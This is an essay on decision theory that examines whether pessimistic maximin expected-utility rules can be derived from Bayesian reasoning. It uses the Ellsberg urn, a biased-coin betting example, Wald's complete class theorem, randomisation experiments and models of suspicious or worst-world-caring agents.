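# Can worst-case decision rules be derived from Bayesian reasoning?

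## What is a pessimistic decision rule, and what would count as deriving it?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when the result of each option depends on facts the agent does not know. On the standard account, usually called Bayesian, the agent weights each option's possible results by their probabilities and takes the option with the best average. An agent who follows a pessimistic, or worst-case, rule calculates each option's average under several probability distributions and compares the options by their lowest averages.

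Pessimistic decision rules have defenders in economics, statistics and philosophy, who disagree about where the pessimism comes from. An agent may be unsure of its probabilities, its models of the world or its own reasoning. Some have hoped that taking these doubts seriously would lead a Bayesian to choose pessimistically. Alternatively, pessimism may be a separate attitude that can't be derived from Bayesian reasoning.

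### Degrees of belief and expected utility

From early on, people have used probability both to describe how often things happen, as in games of dice, and to measure how strongly someone believes something, even where nothing comparable ever repeats. *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa and Marinacci, 2011) traces the second use to Pascal's wager, published in 1670, which applied the arithmetic of gambling to the existence of God. In the 1920s and 1930s, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti tied degrees of belief to behaviour. The odds at which a person will bet on an event show how probable they think it is, and a person whose odds break the laws of probability will accept a series of bets that loses money whatever happens.

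Suppose the agent can list the states, meaning the ways things may turn out, and knows what each option yields in each state. Let P(s) be the probability of state s, and let u(a(s)) be the utility of option a in that state, a number for how much the agent values the outcome. The expected utility of a is the sum over all states:

E_P[u(a)] = Σ P(s) · u(a(s))

A single-prior Bayesian has one probability distribution before new evidence arrives, called a prior, and uses Bayes' rule to revise it when evidence comes in. They pick the option with the highest expected utility under their current distribution. Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that anyone whose preferences satisfy a short list of consistency axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility under some single probability distribution.

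### The Ellsberg urn

The best-known objection came from Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in an undisclosed proportion. A person first chooses between a ticket that pays $100 if a ball drawn from the urn is red and a ticket that pays $100 if it is black. The person then chooses between a ticket on "red or yellow" and a ticket on "black or yellow" for the same urn. Many people choose red in the first case and "black or yellow" in the second. According to Gilboa and Marinacci, a number of experiments have confirmed this pattern.

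No single probability distribution fits this pair of choices. If r, b and y are the probabilities of red, black and yellow, a strict preference for red over black requires r > b. A strict preference for "black or yellow" over "red or yellow" requires b + y > r + y, and so b > r. The size of the prize and the person's attitude to risk make no difference, because every ticket offers the same two outcomes, $100 or nothing. A Bayesian who sees no reason to expect more black balls than yellow ones sets all three probabilities at 1/3 and is indifferent in both choices.

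The Sure-Thing Principle is the Savage axiom that fails here. If two options yield the same thing in some state, what that thing is should not affect the preference between them. Neither ticket pays on yellow in the first choice and both do in the second, so a person who prefers red to black ought to prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow". But paying on yellow changes how much the person knows about each ticket. It takes the black ticket from anywhere between 0 and 60 winning balls to exactly 60, and the red ticket from exactly 30 to anywhere between 30 and 90.

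Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, used the word ambiguity for situations like this, in which the agent has no single probability that it trusts. Others call this Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished calculable risks from uncertainties that nobody can calculate. Ambiguity aversion is a preference for bets with known probabilities over otherwise similar bets with unknown ones. Ellsberg regarded such choices as deliberate and orderly. He said the people who made them didn't actually expect the worst, but acted as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates. The aversion is not universal. Hill (2018), in *Decision under Uncertainty*, notes that when an urn may hold ten colours instead of two, people tend to prefer the urn with the unknown contents.

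### Credal sets and maximin expected utility

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, explained choices like these in two steps. The person has too little information about the urn to settle on one prior, so they treat a set of priors as possible. Because they are averse to uncertainty, they then value each bet by its lowest expected utility over that set.

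Philosophers call such a set of probability distributions, the ones the agent takes seriously, a credal set. Credal sets also arise outside urn problems. In May 2010, Gilboa and Marinacci looked up the ten-year risk of heart disease for an imagined 70-year-old male smoker on five medical websites, and the answers ranged from 25 to 53 per cent. A man who has read all five and has no reason to trust one above the others is in much the same position as someone facing the urn.

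Write C for the credal set. An agent who follows maximin expected utility chooses the option a that attains

max over a of [ min over P in C of E_P[u(a)] ]

The rule is also called maxmin expected utility, MMEU, MEU and Gamma-maximin. For the Ellsberg urn, let C contain every possible split of the sixty balls and let the prize have utility 1. The lowest expected utility is 1/3 for the red ticket and 0 for the black ticket, so the agent takes red. In the second choice, the lowest expected utility is 1/3 for "red or yellow" and 2/3 for "black or yellow", so the agent takes "black or yellow". Any credal set that includes probabilities of black both below and above 1/3 leads to the same two choices.

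Plain maximin is a much harsher rule, under which an agent ignores probabilities and compares options by their worst outcomes. In the Ellsberg urn, every ticket's worst outcome is winning nothing, so plain maximin gives no reason to prefer any ticket to another. Maximin expected utility coincides with plain maximin if C contains every distribution, because for each option one of those distributions puts all its weight on the state where that option does worst. If C contains a single distribution, maximin expected utility is ordinary expected utility.

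In statistics, Abraham Wald recommended minimax solutions, which minimize the largest expected loss, when a prior does not exist or the experimenter does not know it. Gilboa and Schmeidler point out that their rule is the same as Wald's if C is the set of distributions that might be generating the data.

### A coin and two bets

Suppose an agent knows only that a coin's chance of landing heads is between 0.4 and 0.6. The agent can buy two bets for 50 cents each. One pays $1.10 if the coin lands heads, and the other pays $1.10 if it lands tails. The sums are small enough that we can treat utility as equal to money. If the chance of heads is p, the heads bet has an expected value of 1.10p − 0.50 dollars, and the tails bet has an expected value of 1.10(1 − p) − 0.50 dollars.

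| Option | Expected value at p = 0.4 | At p = 0.5 | At p = 0.6 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads bet | −6 cents | +5 cents | +16 cents | −6 cents |
| Tails bet | +16 cents | +5 cents | −6 cents | −6 cents |
| Both bets | +10 cents | +10 cents | +10 cents | +10 cents |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent who follows maximin expected utility and can take only one of the bets refuses either one, because its lowest expected value is −6 cents and refusing is worth 0. The same agent accepts the two bets together, because exactly one of them must win, so the pair costs $1 and pays $1.10. The bets hedge each other because their worst cases lie at opposite ends of the interval, so no value of p is bad for both. In general, the lowest expected value of a sum is never below the sum of the lowest expected values, and it is often above it, as +10 cents is above −12 cents here.

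A Bayesian who puts the probability of heads at 0.5 expects to gain 5 cents from either bet and buys whichever is on offer. Changing the probability does not reproduce the pessimist's behaviour. A Bayesian refuses the heads bet only if p, the probability of heads, is at most 5/11 (about 0.455), and refuses the tails bet only if p is at least 6/11 (about 0.545). No value of p meets both conditions, so every Bayesian wants at least one of the bets, provided that the offer itself gives no information about the coin.

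Ramsey's way of measuring belief also gives a different result for the pessimist. A Bayesian whose utility is linear in money has one fair price for a ticket that pays $1 on heads, and that price in dollars is the Bayesian's probability of heads. The pessimist will pay at most 40 cents for the ticket and will not sell one for less than 60. At prices in between, the pessimist prefers not to trade.

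### Why the rule can look ad hoc

The agent does not know this coin's chance of heads or which side it will land on. The agent averages over the sides and assumes the worst about the chance. Someone who assumed the worst about both would be following plain maximin and would refuse any bet that could lose. Someone who averaged over both, perhaps by treating every chance between 0.4 and 0.6 as equally likely, would get a probability of 0.5 and an expected gain of 5 cents. Maximin expected utility lies between these two policies. Nothing in its formula justifies treating chance and side differently, or taking the minimum over the chances rather than the maximum or some mixture.

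I find no fault with Gilboa and Marinacci's argument for half of the rule, which is to hold a set of distributions. They argue that an agent without grounds for any particular prior could only pick one arbitrarily, and that an arbitrary prior is a poor basis for weighty decisions. Symmetry helps in choosing a prior for urns and coins, but seldom elsewhere. Suppose that someone who knows little about the climate gives a probability of 50 per cent to a warming of at least four degrees within ten years. The same reasoning would give 50 per cent to a warming of at least five degrees, which leaves no probability for anything in between.

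However, the argument doesn't justify ranking options by their minimum expected utility, because an optimist could accept all of it and rank them by their maximum instead.

An agent's credal set may reflect its tastes as well as its beliefs. Suppose the agent knows nothing about an urn of black and white balls, and its set contains every possible composition. As Hill points out, the agent would then rather bet on black from an urn known to hold one black ball and 99 white ones than on black from the unknown urn. Such caution seems extreme. A smaller set, with chances of black from 0.4 to 0.6 for example, would avoid it, but the information about the urn does not determine those numbers. They may express a further belief about the urn or a greater tolerance for uncertainty, which is a matter of taste. Hill reports a theorem that makes the two hard to separate. If two agents follow the rule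 and have the same utility function, the first is more averse to uncertainty than the second exactly when the first agent's credal set contains the second's.

Pessimism can come from the width of the set of probabilities as well as from judging each bet by its worst expected value. With an interval from 0.46 to 0.54, the worst expected value of either coin bet is a gain of about half a cent, so the pessimist buys. A derivation that starts from a wide interval without justifying it may assume part of the pessimism it is supposed to establish.

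### Three things a derivation may mean

The claim that pessimism follows from Bayesian reasoning can be stronger or weaker, depending on what "follows" means. The strongest version is an entailment, which derives pessimism from premises that a person can accept without already favouring it. Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that anyone whose preferences satisfy their axioms ranks options by maximin expected utility for some credal set, but one of those axioms, uncertainty aversion, already rules out a liking for ambiguity. In the coin example, an entailment would have to start from the agent's ignorance of the chance and end with the refusal of each single bet, without a premise that simply gives the worst chance more weight than the best.

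A performance argument is a defence of the rule by what it provably achieves, such as a guaranteed level of reward. The pessimist with the coin has such a guarantee, because the pessimist's choice has a non-negative expected value for every chance of heads in the interval. A Bayesian who assigns heads a probability of 0.5 and buys the heads bet loses 6 cents on average if the true chance is 0.4, but the pessimist forgoes an average gain of 16 cents if the true chance is 0.6. Proving that the rule provides a guarantee does not settle whether the guarantee is worth the forgone gain, which depends on how much the agent cares about guarantees.

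The weakest claim is an as-if match, a result showing that pessimistic choices coincide with those of some Bayesian, whatever the agent's real reasons. A Bayesian who suspects that whoever offers a bet knows which way the coin leans may refuse both single bets, as the pessimist does, but for a different reason. Nehring (2016) makes a related point about representation theorems, the results that connect axioms on preferences with a formula such as expected utility. He writes that their proper function is to redescribe a class of behaviours compactly, and that nobody can infer the motives behind behaviour by formal reasoning alone. An as-if match can also hold for each choice separately without holding for all of them together. A probability of 0.4 for heads accounts for refusing the heads bet, and a probability of 0.6 for heads accounts for refusing the tails bet, but a Bayesian who learns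 nothing from the offers cannot hold both.

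## Is every worst-case choice also the best choice for some single prior?

Suppose the agent with the coin may take the heads bet, take the tails bet or decline, but can't take both. The pessimist still declines, which no Bayesian would do, because every Bayesian wants at least one of the bets.

The agent in the example could also toss a second coin, one it knows to be fair, and let the result decide which bet to take. Theorems that go back to Abraham Wald's work in the 1940s imply that, once an agent can choose at random in this way, its worst-case choice is also the best choice for some prior. The example seems to show a worst-case choice that no prior explains because it leaves out this option.

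### Risk functions and the complete class theorem

Wald studied statistical procedures, such as rules for estimating a coin's bias from a series of tosses. The risk of a procedure, r(θ), is its expected loss when θ is the true value of the unknown quantity, so each procedure has one risk for each θ. One procedure dominates another if its risk is never higher and is lower for at least one θ. A procedure is admissible if no other procedure dominates it.

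There are two ways to turn a risk function into a single score. With a prior over θ, the statistician can average the risk, and the procedure with the lowest average is the Bayes solution for that prior. Without a prior, the statistician can score each procedure by its highest risk and choose the one with the lowest score. This is the minimax solution, which is maximin expected utility in terms of losses. *Towards Machine Wald* (Owhadi and Scovel, 2015) describes Wald's minimax problem as a game in which the statistician picks a procedure and the Universe picks the θ that makes it perform worst. This opponent is only a way of defining the worst case, and the theorems don't assume it exists.

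Wald (1947) proved the complete class theorem in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*. It states that, under "some weak conditions", for every procedure that is not a Bayes solution for any prior, there is a Bayes solution whose risk is no higher at any θ. A statistician who cares only about risk therefore loses nothing by considering only Bayes solutions.

In Owhadi and Scovel's formulation, the theorem requires that the candidate distributions have densities, that the loss be a convex function of the estimate, and that the set of possible decisions be compact (for a set of numbers, closed and bounded). Lucien Le Cam later dropped the density and compactness requirements and replaced the requirement of a bounded loss with a weaker continuity condition. In his version, the procedure that does at least as well may be only a limit of Bayes solutions, and there may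 be no single prior for which it is best.

For problems with finitely many states, such as most textbook urn problems, a lemma David Pearce proved in 1984 is easier to apply. Greinecker and Kuzmics (2022), in *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty*, restate this game theory result for decision problems. In their version, if an option is not best under any prior, then some random choice among the available options has a higher expected utility in every state.

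### Why the toss beats declining

To see how the lemma works, suppose the coin's chance of heads is either 0.4 or 0.6. Each option has two expected values, in cents, one for each chance. The heads bet is (−6, 16), the tails bet is (16, −6) and declining is (0, 0). If we choose between the bets at random, the expected values lie on the straight line between those of the two bets on a graph. Choosing by a fair toss gives the midpoint, (5, 5), which is better than declining in both cases.

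A prior puts weight w on the chance 0.4 and 1 − w on 0.6, and scores each option by the weighted average of its two values. In the graph, each prior corresponds to a family of parallel straight lines, and its best options lie on the outermost line that still touches the set of available points. When the agent can randomise, the available points form a shape with no dents, so every undominated point is best for some prior. Without randomisation, only three separate points are available. Declining lies below the straight line joining the two bets, so no prior makes it best, even though neither bet dominates it.

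The calculation for the full interval of chances from 0.4 to 0.6 is just as short. If the chance of heads is p, the toss has an expected value of

½(1.10p − 0.50) + ½(1.10(1 − p) − 0.50) = 0.05 dollars

The p cancels, so the fair toss gains an expected 5 cents at every bias. If the agent instead bets on heads with probability q and on tails otherwise, the lowest expected value over the interval is 5 − 11·|2q − 1| cents. This is −6 cents if the agent takes one of the bets outright, and it is highest only at q = ½, so the fair toss is the pessimist's unique choice.

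### The least favourable prior

A Bayesian who gives heads a probability of p can expect 1.10·max(p, 1 − p) − 0.50 dollars from the better bet. This is lowest at p = 0.5, where it is 5 cents. So 0.5 is the least favourable prior, the one under which the best available expected utility is lowest. The fair toss guarantees the same 5 cents.

John von Neumann's minimax theorem, which he proved for games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, explains the coincidence. For a decision problem it takes the form

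max over a of [ min over P in C of E_P[u(a)] ] = min over P in C of [ max over a of E_P[u(a)] ]

The left side is the best guarantee the agent can obtain, and the right side is the best expected utility available under the least favourable prior. The two sides are equal if there are finitely many states and basic options, a ranges over all random choices among the options, and the credal set C is closed (it contains its limit points) and convex (it contains every average of its members). If the agent can't randomise, the right side may be larger. In the coin problem, the left side is then 0, which the agent gets by declining, and the right side is still 5 cents. Owhadi and Scovel note that such a gap is also the general case in statistics, which is why the theory includes randomised estimators.

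A maximin choice must be best under the least favourable prior whenever the two sides are equal. Call their common value v, the maximin choice a\* and the least favourable prior P\*. The expected utility of a\* is at least v under every distribution in C, including P\*. Since no option achieves more than v under P\*, a\* achieves exactly v and is a best choice under that prior.

Kuzmics (2017) concludes in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty* that someone who follows Wald, a "Waldian", always chooses as if maximising expected utility, even when using the minimax rule. The Waldian's preferences may still differ from a Bayesian's. A Bayesian who assigns heads a probability of 0.5 is indifferent between the heads bet, the tails bet and the toss. The pessimist strictly prefers the toss to declining, and declining to either bet. An observer who only sees the agent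 toss a coin and take the bet it selects can't tell whether the agent is the Bayesian or the pessimist.

The match also requires the toss to be free. Suppose the agent cannot randomise for free but can buy a coin toss for 1 cent. The pessimist buys it, because it guarantees an expected gain of 4 cents after the fee, while the worst case for either bet alone is 0. A Bayesian never buys it, because under any prior at least one of the bets is worth 5 cents or more without the toss.

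### When randomising fails to hedge

The decision theorist Howard Raiffa used a coin toss in 1961 as an objection to Ellsberg's urn choices. In a later version of the example, one urn holds 49 white balls and 51 red ones, and another holds 100 green and yellow balls in an unknown proportion. A person can bet on white, green or yellow. Betting on white gives a 49 per cent chance of winning, while tossing a fair coin to choose between green and yellow gives a 50 per cent chance, whatever the second urn contains.

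*Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang, 2023) lists reasons why an ambiguity-averse person might bet on white anyway. The person may not think of tossing a coin, may not follow the argument, may have no coin, or may be unable to commit to the result. For example, suppose the toss in the coin problem picks the heads bet. A pessimist who reconsiders then faces a worst case of −6 cents from going ahead, 0 from declining and +5 cents from tossing again. This pessimist keeps tossing, or gives up and declines.

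The order of events also matters. The figure of +5 cents comes from averaging over the two results of the toss for each possible chance of heads, then taking the lowest average. The pessimist could instead take the worst chance separately for each result of the toss and then average, which gives −6 cents. The second calculation is right if somebody can choose the betting coin after seeing which bet the toss has picked, because that person could supply a coin with a 0.4 chance of heads against the heads bet and one with a 0.6 chance against the tails bet. Declining is then the maximin choice, though a Bayesian who expected such an opponent would decline too. If the bias is already fixed when the agent tosses, the chance of heads is the same whichever bet the toss picks, so the agent is still guaranteed an expected gain of 5 cents.

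In models of ambiguity aversion by Kota Saito and by Shaowei Ke and Qi Zhang, randomising does not protect the agent if someone fills the unknown urn after the toss. Baillon, Halevy and Li (2021), in *Randomize at your own Risk*, tested whether timing affects people's choices. Subjects could bet on the colour of a chip drawn from a bag with one red and one blue chip, to win €10, or from a bag of unknown composition, to win €10.20. When subjects chose a colour and then a bag, about 50 per cent chose the known bag. When they chose a bag for each colour and a die determined which choice counted, between 25 and 29 per cent chose the known bag for both. Choosing the unknown bag for both colours gives a 50 per cent chance of €10.20 whatever chip comes out, so the die had the same effect as Raiffa's coin.

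It made little difference whether they threw the die before or after drawing the chips. In a follow-up study, filling the unknown bag after the throw did not raise ambiguity aversion back to its level in the single choice. Baillon and colleagues infer that about half of the ambiguity-averse subjects treated the experiment as one combined decision, while the other half considered each choice separately. They also found no sign that people facing a single choice mentally tossed a coin to decide. Wald's theorems describe what an agent who randomises would do, but many people apparently don't randomise unless the randomisation is built into the situation.

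Kuzmics and colleagues offered some subjects the coin toss as a ready-made option. A third party would toss the coin after someone had drawn the balls, so nobody could back out or tamper with the urn. Some subjects first watched two videos, one explaining why the toss wins half the time and the other pointing out that, once the coin has landed, the chance of winning is again unknown.

| Share betting on white | No video | Both videos |
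|---|---|---|
| No toss among the options | 45% | 58% |
| Toss among the options | 37% | 23% |

With both videos, offering the toss clearly affected the share of people betting on white, although Kuzmics and colleagues chose that comparison only after seeing the data. The effects of the videos are less certain. The rise from 45 to 58 per cent could easily be chance, and the fall from 37 to 23 per cent is on the edge of conventional significance. The results are consistent with people wanting to avoid ambiguity and using a toss to do so when one is provided. However, when the toss was on offer, 13 of 56 people bet on white after both videos, which neither a Bayesian nor a maximin agent would do.

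### Randomness already in the problem

An agent may not need its own coin to randomize. In *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion*, Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023) used the same two urns but added two draws, with replacement, from the green and yellow urn before the draw that counted. Subjects chose in advance which colour to bet on after each possible pair of draws: green–green, green–yellow, yellow–green or yellow–yellow.

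Let ω be the share of green balls. Green–yellow has a probability of ω(1 − ω), and so has yellow–green. Whatever the urn contains, the two mixed results are equally likely, and their order works like a fair coin. Consider someone who plans to bet on white after both of them. Betting on green after one and yellow after the other would raise the overall chance of winning by

ω(1 − ω)·[ω + (1 − ω) − 0.98] = 0.02·ω(1 − ω)

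This is positive unless the urn holds only one colour. More generally, Kuzmics and colleagues prove that any plan to bet on white after two or more of the four results is dominated by one that does not randomise. A maximin agent whose credal set contains every composition of the urn bets on green after two greens, on yellow after two yellows, and on a different colour after each of the two mixed results. That plan wins at least half the time for every ω, and it is best for a Bayesian with a symmetric prior.

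Of the 27 subjects, 18 chose dominated plans, though with so small a sample the true share could be anywhere from about 46 to 83 per cent. The most common plan, chosen by 13 subjects, was to bet on white after both mixed results and otherwise on the colour that had come up twice. Kuzmics and colleagues conclude that the usual models of ambiguity aversion fail here just as expected utility fails in Ellsberg's original experiment. They answer the objection that the task was confusing by noting that 15 of the 17 subjects who bet on white after both mixed results said they would also have bet on white without the extra draws. The experiment is evidence against maximin expected utility as a description of how people choose, but it doesn't bear on whether an agent should follow it.

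Greinecker and Kuzmics found a similar effect in financial markets. Economists have used ambiguity aversion to explain why many people stay out of the stock market. In the simplest version, an asset will be worth either 1 or −1, and a risk-neutral trader can buy or sell up to one unit at a known price. If the trader's probabilities for the higher value range from 1/4 to 3/4, the asset's expected value ranges from −1/2 to 1/2. A maximin trader refuses to trade at any price between those two values. A Bayesian trader has a single expected value for the asset, buys at any price below it, sells at any price above it, and is indifferent only when the price equals it.

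Now suppose the trader must place a limit order before the price appears, fixing how much to buy or sell at each price. For example, let the price be −0.2 or 0.2 with equal probability, regardless of the asset's final value x. Buying at −0.2 gains x + 0.2, and selling at 0.2 gains 0.2 − x. The average gain is 0.2 whatever x is, so an order that never trades is dominated. The random price replaces the toss, so the trader doesn't have to randomise.

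Greinecker and Kuzmics extend the argument to traders who dislike risk, to prices that carry information about value, and to uncertainty about how prices and values are related. Their theorem covers any trader who evaluates known risks by expected utility and never picks an order when another is better under every model the trader considers. It also requires either that no single price has positive probability or that the trader does not seek risk. Every limit order such a trader chooses is also best for some Bayesian with the same utility function. If the trader has a credal set, its closed convex hull, which adds averages and limits of the distributions in the set, always contains a suitable prior, so the Bayesian's prior need not be more extreme than those distributions.

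The result depends on the trader committing to an order before seeing the price. A maximin trader who sees the price first can refuse to trade, as in the original explanation of why people avoid stocks. One who has already placed an order may want to cancel it after seeing the price.

### A prior that changes with the options

The theorems supply a prior for each decision problem, but they don't guarantee that one prior will work for several problems. To test this in the coin example, we can assume the agent is always able to toss a fair or uneven coin, and compare its choices under different offers.

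| Options | Maximin choice | Probability of heads that makes it best |
|---|---|---|
| Heads bet or decline | Decline | 5/11 or less |
| Tails bet or decline | Decline | 6/11 or more |
| Heads bet, tails bet or decline | Fair toss between the bets | Exactly 0.5 |
| The same, but the tails bet pays $1.30 | Heads bet with probability 13/24, otherwise tails bet | Exactly 13/24, about 0.542 |

The last two rows differ only in the prize for tails. Raising it from $1.10 to $1.30 moves the matching probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.542, although the agent has learned nothing about the coin. A larger prize for tails would not change a Bayesian's probability of heads.

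A belief should also guide an agent's other choices. An agent who really gave heads a probability of 0.5 would pay 45 cents for a ticket worth $1 on heads. The pessimist chooses the fair toss when both bets are available, as that agent might, but won't pay more than 40 cents for the ticket.

*Inferring preferences from choices under uncertainty* (Kuzmics 2012), an earlier version of Kuzmics's article, states what appears to be a stronger claim. It says that if people can randomise, their optimal choices in a whole set of decision problems also fit a preference that satisfies Savage's axioms. The first two rows of the table show that this can't hold for choices the agent makes one problem at a time, but it can hold if the agent chooses its answers to the whole set together. Suppose the pessimist knows that it will receive both single offers and that a fair toss will decide which of its answers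 counts. Accepting both then has an expected value of 5 cents at every bias, so the pessimist accepts both, as a Bayesian with a probability of 0.5 would. But the pessimist has to know about the second offer when it answers the first, while that Bayesian would accept either offer on its own.

Wald didn't present these priors as opinions. According to his collaborator Jacob Wolfowitz, whom Owhadi and Scovel quote, he used Bayes solutions "only as a tool". One finds the least favourable prior by using the agent's options and utilities to identify the distribution in its credal set under which it can achieve least. Anyone who does this already assumes that the agent is trying to secure the best guarantee. A Bayesian could adopt the resulting prior for one problem and make the pessimist's choice, but Bayesian reasoning gives no reason to pick that prior over another.

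## Can special beliefs or values make a single-prior Bayesian act pessimistically?

The priors in Wald's theorems change whenever the options do, so they can't be anyone's settled opinion about the coin. A different approach is to keep a single prior and give the Bayesian unusual beliefs or values. The argument that every Bayesian wants at least one of the two coin bets assumed that the coin's chance of heads is unrelated to which bet the agent receives or takes, and that the agent values a bet by its average winnings. If either assumption is dropped, a Bayesian can refuse each bet alone and still accept the pair.

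### An opponent who picks the coin after the bet

*Knightian uncertainty* (Nate Soares, 2014) discusses an imaginary Bayesian, Paranoid Perry, who believes that nature resolves every ambiguity against him. In the coin example, Perry thinks that after he chooses a bet, nature supplies the coin that is worst for him within the interval. He therefore refuses each bet on its own but accepts both together.

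Perry's choices agree with maximin expected utility for every possible set of bets, because he calculates

E[u(a), given that Perry chooses a] = min over P in C of E_P[u(a)]

A least favourable prior is a single distribution for a whole set of options. Perry thinks his choice affects the coin, so he has a separate distribution for each option. He can assign heads a probability of 0.4 after one choice and 0.6 after another.

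Perry's pessimism comes entirely from his belief about nature's motives, but he also needs a view about how much nature controls. In the Ellsberg urn, he has to believe that nature picks the mix of black and yellow balls but can't interfere with the draw. If he thought it controlled the draw too, he would be following plain maximin. A maximin agent also refuses the heads bet even if the coin has already landed out of sight. To match that, Perry must think that nature can change the past or that it predicted his choice.

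A Bayesian could hold a weaker version of the belief. Suppose an agent gives probability q to a hostile nature and otherwise expects heads with probability 0.5. The value of the heads bet, in cents, is then

q·(−6) + (1 − q)·5 = 5 − 11q

The agent refuses each bet if q is at least 5/11, about 45 per cent. For any bet on the coin, this agent behaves exactly like a maximin agent whose range of chances is 0.5 − 0.1q to 0.5 + 0.1q. A 60 per cent suspicion narrows the range to 0.44–0.56. So an observer can't tell whether the agent has a moderate suspicion over a wide range of chances or complete certainty over a narrow one.

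The two respond differently to evidence. Suppose the agent makes 100 free trial bets, each with a new coin, and wins 50 of them. If nature were hostile, the agent would win only about 40 per cent of such bets. By Bayes' rule, a 60 per cent probability that nature is hostile therefore falls to about 16 per cent, and the heads bet is now worth about 3 cents. Perry is certain that nature is hostile, so he attributes the 50 wins to luck and refuses the next bet.

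Soares argues that Perry isn't even cautious in the ordinary sense. In his Game of Drawers, a player chooses drawer A or drawer B without knowing which of two boxes they are in.

| | Drawer A | Average of A | Drawer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 99% lose $1,000, 1% gain $99,300 | +$3 | +$2 for certain |
| Box 2 | 99% lose $1,000, 1% gain $99,500 | +$5 | +$10 for certain |

Perry expects nature to give him box 1 and chooses drawer A, because its average there is a dollar higher. He will almost certainly lose $1,000. A Bayesian with utility equal to money takes drawer B unless the probability of box 1 is above 5/6. Maximin expected utility agrees with Perry, since the lowest average is $3 for drawer A and $2 for drawer B. The rule protects against uncertainty about the box but does not limit the risk from the known odds inside it. A defender might answer that limiting ordinary risk was always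 the job of the utilities. That is fair, but the defender can then no longer claim that the rule protects people when things go badly.

### An offerer who may know more

People often have reason to suspect the person who offers a bet, though they seldom have reason to think that nature is hostile. The offer is evidence about the coin, because someone who knows nothing about the coin loses an average of 5 cents by selling either bet, while someone who knows that it favours tails gains an average of 6 cents by selling the heads bet.

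Suppose the chance of heads is 0.4 or 0.6, with equal probability, and the agent assigns probability q to the offerer knowing which. An informed offerer sells only the bet that is bad for the buyer, and an uninformed offerer picks a bet at random. When the agent is offered the heads bet, its probability that the chance is 0.4 rises from 1/2 to (1 + q)/2, and its probability of heads falls to 0.5 − 0.1q. The bet is again worth 5 − 11q cents. An offer of the tails bet raises the probability of heads by the same amount. The agent can refuse both single offers without contradiction because each offer gives it different evidence.

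Morris (1997), in *Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information*, argues that this kind of suspicion explains much of what economists attribute to ambiguity aversion. When someone doesn't know the true probability of an event, the other party to a bet may have better information and would profit from it. In his model, two people with different priors each see a private signal about an event, then simultaneously decide whether to accept a bet at a given price. Each knows that the other accepts only if their signal is favorable enough, so the other's willingness to bet is bad news.

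In one of Morris's examples, the effect is so strong that no bet takes place unless one person's odds for the event are more than four times the other's. Someone who initially gives the event a 75 per cent chance (odds of three to one) will therefore never bet with someone who initially gives it 50 per cent (even odds). Without the private signals, both would welcome a bet at any price between 50 and 75 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens.

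If the signals vary smoothly enough, each person buys the ticket at low prices, sells it at high prices and does neither in between. A maximin agent has a similar gap between buying and selling prices. With only a few signals, this pattern can fail. Morris describes a person with a prior of 5/6 and an unfavourable signal who buys at a price between 2/3 and 5/7, refuses at a somewhat lower price, and buys again below 5/9. When the price drops past 2/3, a seller with favourable news about the event stops accepting, so the seller's acceptance becomes a worse sign for the buyer. By contrast, a maximin agent who would buy at one price would also buy at any lower price.

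Suspicion does not explain Ellsberg's choices when the person may bet on either colour. The experimenter may know what is in the urn, but the person learns nothing about it from being offered both colours. The table for the coin example shows the same difference. Its values are in cents, and its last two columns assume a suspicion of 60 per cent.

| Offer | Maximin, chances from 0.4 to 0.6 | Nature may pick the coin after the bet | Offerer may know the coin |
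|---|---|---|---|
| Heads bet alone | −6 | −1.6 | −1.6 |
| Tails bet alone | −6 | −1.6 | −1.6 |
| Free choice of one bet | −6 | −1.6 | +5 |
| Both bets | +10 | +10 | +10 |

Morris answers that people have learned a sensible rule of thumb, to beware of anyone who invites them to bet, and keep using it where it doesn't apply. The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein have also explained Ellsberg's choices as misapplied habits. Dominiak and Duersch (2015), in *Benevolent and Malevolent Ellsberg Games*, question whether subjects see the task as a one-person decision. These explanations may be right about people in laboratories, but they don't give a Bayesian who understands the offer a reason to turn down a free choice of bets.

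Morris admits that explaining choices by hidden information can come close to a tautology, because one can always imagine that somebody knows something. He proposes that an agent is truly averse to uncertainty if hidden information can explain each of its choices, but only if the other party knows something different each time. Refusing the two single coin bets doesn't meet this condition, because one suspicion about the offerer explains both refusals.

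### Caring only about the worst world

Soares's other imaginary agent, Cautious Caul, believes that the world has a separate part for every chance of heads between 0.4 and 0.6, each containing a version of himself. He doesn't expect nature to do anything, but he cares only about the version with the worst odds. Which version that is depends on the bet he takes, so he refuses either bet alone. He accepts the pair, which gains the same amount in every part of the world.

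Like Perry, Caul matches maximin expected utility exactly. He counts as a Bayesian because his utility is the lowest average gain across all the worlds, rather than the money in any one of them. Since he is sure that all the worlds exist, he has no further uncertainty to average over.

Such freedom in choosing utilities could make the result trivial. If utility may depend on the option itself, one can assign a utility of 1 to whatever an agent picks and 0 to the alternatives. Every agent then counts as a Bayesian who maximises expected utility, even one who always takes the first option in alphabetical order.

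Caul's utilities don't have to depend on his options in that way if we define an outcome as a full list of what happens in each world. Caul values a list by its lowest entry, so, unlike the alphabetical agent, he gives the same value to any two options that produce the same list. It is also no objection that Caul rejects two things separately but accepts them together. Soares compares this to two potions that each make a person ill but together give superpowers. Nobody would think it irrational to refuse either one alone but drink both.

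So the representation rules out very little. An agent who cared only about the best world, or about the average, would fit it equally well. Caul's pessimism comes entirely from caring only about the worst world, which has the same effect as the minimum in the maximin formula.

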